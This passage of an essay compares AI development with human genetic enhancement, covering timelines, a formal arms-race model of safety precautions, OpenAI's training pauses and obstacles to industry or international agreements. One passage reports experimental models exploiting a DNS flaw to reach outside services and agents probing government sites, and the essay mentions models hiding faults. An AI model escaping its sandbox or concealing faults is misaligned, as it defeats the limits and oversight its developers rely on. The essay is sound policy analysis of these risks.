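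Ordinary work may not be changing as fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The difference is not surprising, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The gap suggests that people may have more time than the METR trend implies before AI systems can do long, messy jobs unsupervised.

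AI has already sped up research considerably at Anthropic, which may be moving faster than its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Competition can thus lead developers to withhold information that governments would need to decide whether to slow it down.

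### Whether slow change is safer

Supporters of human enhancement count its slowness as an advantage. Even a scaled-up programme might take 15 to 30 years to develop, and the first children would need about 20 more to grow up. Researchers publish their methods, clinics advertise and many parents would hold back at first, so the change would be gradual and hard to hide. A legislature that needs five years to pass a law could act several times before the first enhanced adults held any power, whereas an AI developer might release 20 models in the time it takes to pass one law.

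A slower process also leaves more time to think about each step. An older worker would see less change during one career, and courts, schools and professions could adapt while still run by people who remembered the old arrangements.

A slow mistake also takes a long time to end. Suppose clinics adopt a genetic score whose use slightly lowers kindness, and 100,000 children a year are born with its help. If the problem becomes clear only when the oldest turn 20, there will already be two million of them. Even if the clinics stop at once, the youngest will be working until about 90 years after the first birth, assuming they retire at 70. Teachers might notice cruelty in a seven-year-old much sooner, but they would be less likely to notice it in a child who was charming and patient.

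Speed can be measured in calendar time or by how many steps people take before they learn how an earlier one turned out. If evidence about adult character takes 20 years to arrive, clinics will create 20 yearly cohorts without it. If a subtle fault in an AI model takes nine months to discover, its developer will release about three more models in the meantime. AI developers therefore take fewer steps before getting feedback, provided that they look for the fault and the model doesn't hide it. Governments and courts work at the same speed in both cases, so they have more time to respond to enhancement.

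Clinics could reduce the delay by enhancing a small group and waiting until its members grew up before offering the same changes to everyone. Other parents would have to wait a generation, and those who feared their children would fall behind might refuse. AI developers can run a comparable trial in weeks by releasing a model to a few thousand users, so they have less excuse for skipping it.

### A race for first place

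Developers still have a reason to skip precautions if being first is valuable enough. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this as a race between n teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

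A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth the safety level times e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes disaster more likely by x. Gain and loss balance when

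safety level = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
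| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger. Teams that know they are weak take risks with safety because they have little chance otherwise, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

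Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no term for benevolence, but checking whether an AI would deceive or exploit people is one of the precautions a hurried team might skip. The model's main weakness is assuming that the first success ends the race. In 2026 developers release rival models one after another and can still overtake each other. The model also implies that publishing each developer's abilities could intensify a race. This is awkward for regulators because, as Armstrong and colleagues accept, secrecy can make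 it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

The model fits enhancement less well. No family wins everything by having the first enhanced child, and parents who skip precautions put their own child at risk. States competing for the ablest citizens would fit the model better, but a state that led in enhanced births would gain an advantage only about 20 years later, which gives rivals time to copy it.

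### Who would have to agree

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that one developer can slow down for a while. After a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold, and that tighter security had been very costly and caused delays. The company estimated that monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored.

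OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Nothing comparable could exist for enhanced people, because a ban on embryo selection would not affect those already born.

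Both pauses concerned security and were short. At METR's doubling time, time horizons grow by only about 7% in eleven days, so OpenAI fell only slightly behind. But if it paused for a year, a rival that kept going could gain a tenfold lead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's answer to this problem, in which all developers would show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed thresholds. OpenAI has not yet said where the thresholds would be or what would count as passing.

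Few companies would have to sign such an agreement, but they are fierce competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, and that consensus might be difficult. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing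 a slowdown.

Governments could remove that obstacle by ordering a slowdown, but they also compete with each other. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

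Restraining enhancement would involve far more people, including parents, doctors, clinics and nearly every government. National laws already differ. American clinics can sell predictions of an embryo's IQ, whereas British clinics may test embryos for serious inherited conditions but may not select them for intelligence. Britain bans implanting edited embryos, and China made it a crime in 2021, after a court had imprisoned He Jiankui. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos, but the ban is a clause in annual spending bills and has to be renewed each year. Rules on editing are therefore stricter than rules on selection, the method parents can already buy.

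An agreement to restrain AI would need fewer parties than one to restrain human enhancement, but it would have to be closer to unanimous. If each party independently had a 90% chance of joining, all of five parties would join 59% of the time, while all of 50 would join only about 0.5% of the time. However, a single AI developer that stayed out could sell a ruthless model worldwide within days. If a single country allowed parents to choose ruthless children, most children elsewhere would be unaffected, and other governments would have about 20 years to prepare before the first of those children started work.

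Enforcing a ban on enhancement could also be more intrusive than inspecting an AI developer's offices and data centres. A state can inspect clinics and license the companies that sell genetic scores, but catching parents who go abroad could require the pregnancy tests that Metzl imagines. Governments have abused control over reproduction before, so a democracy might reasonably accept more evasion by parents than by AI companies.
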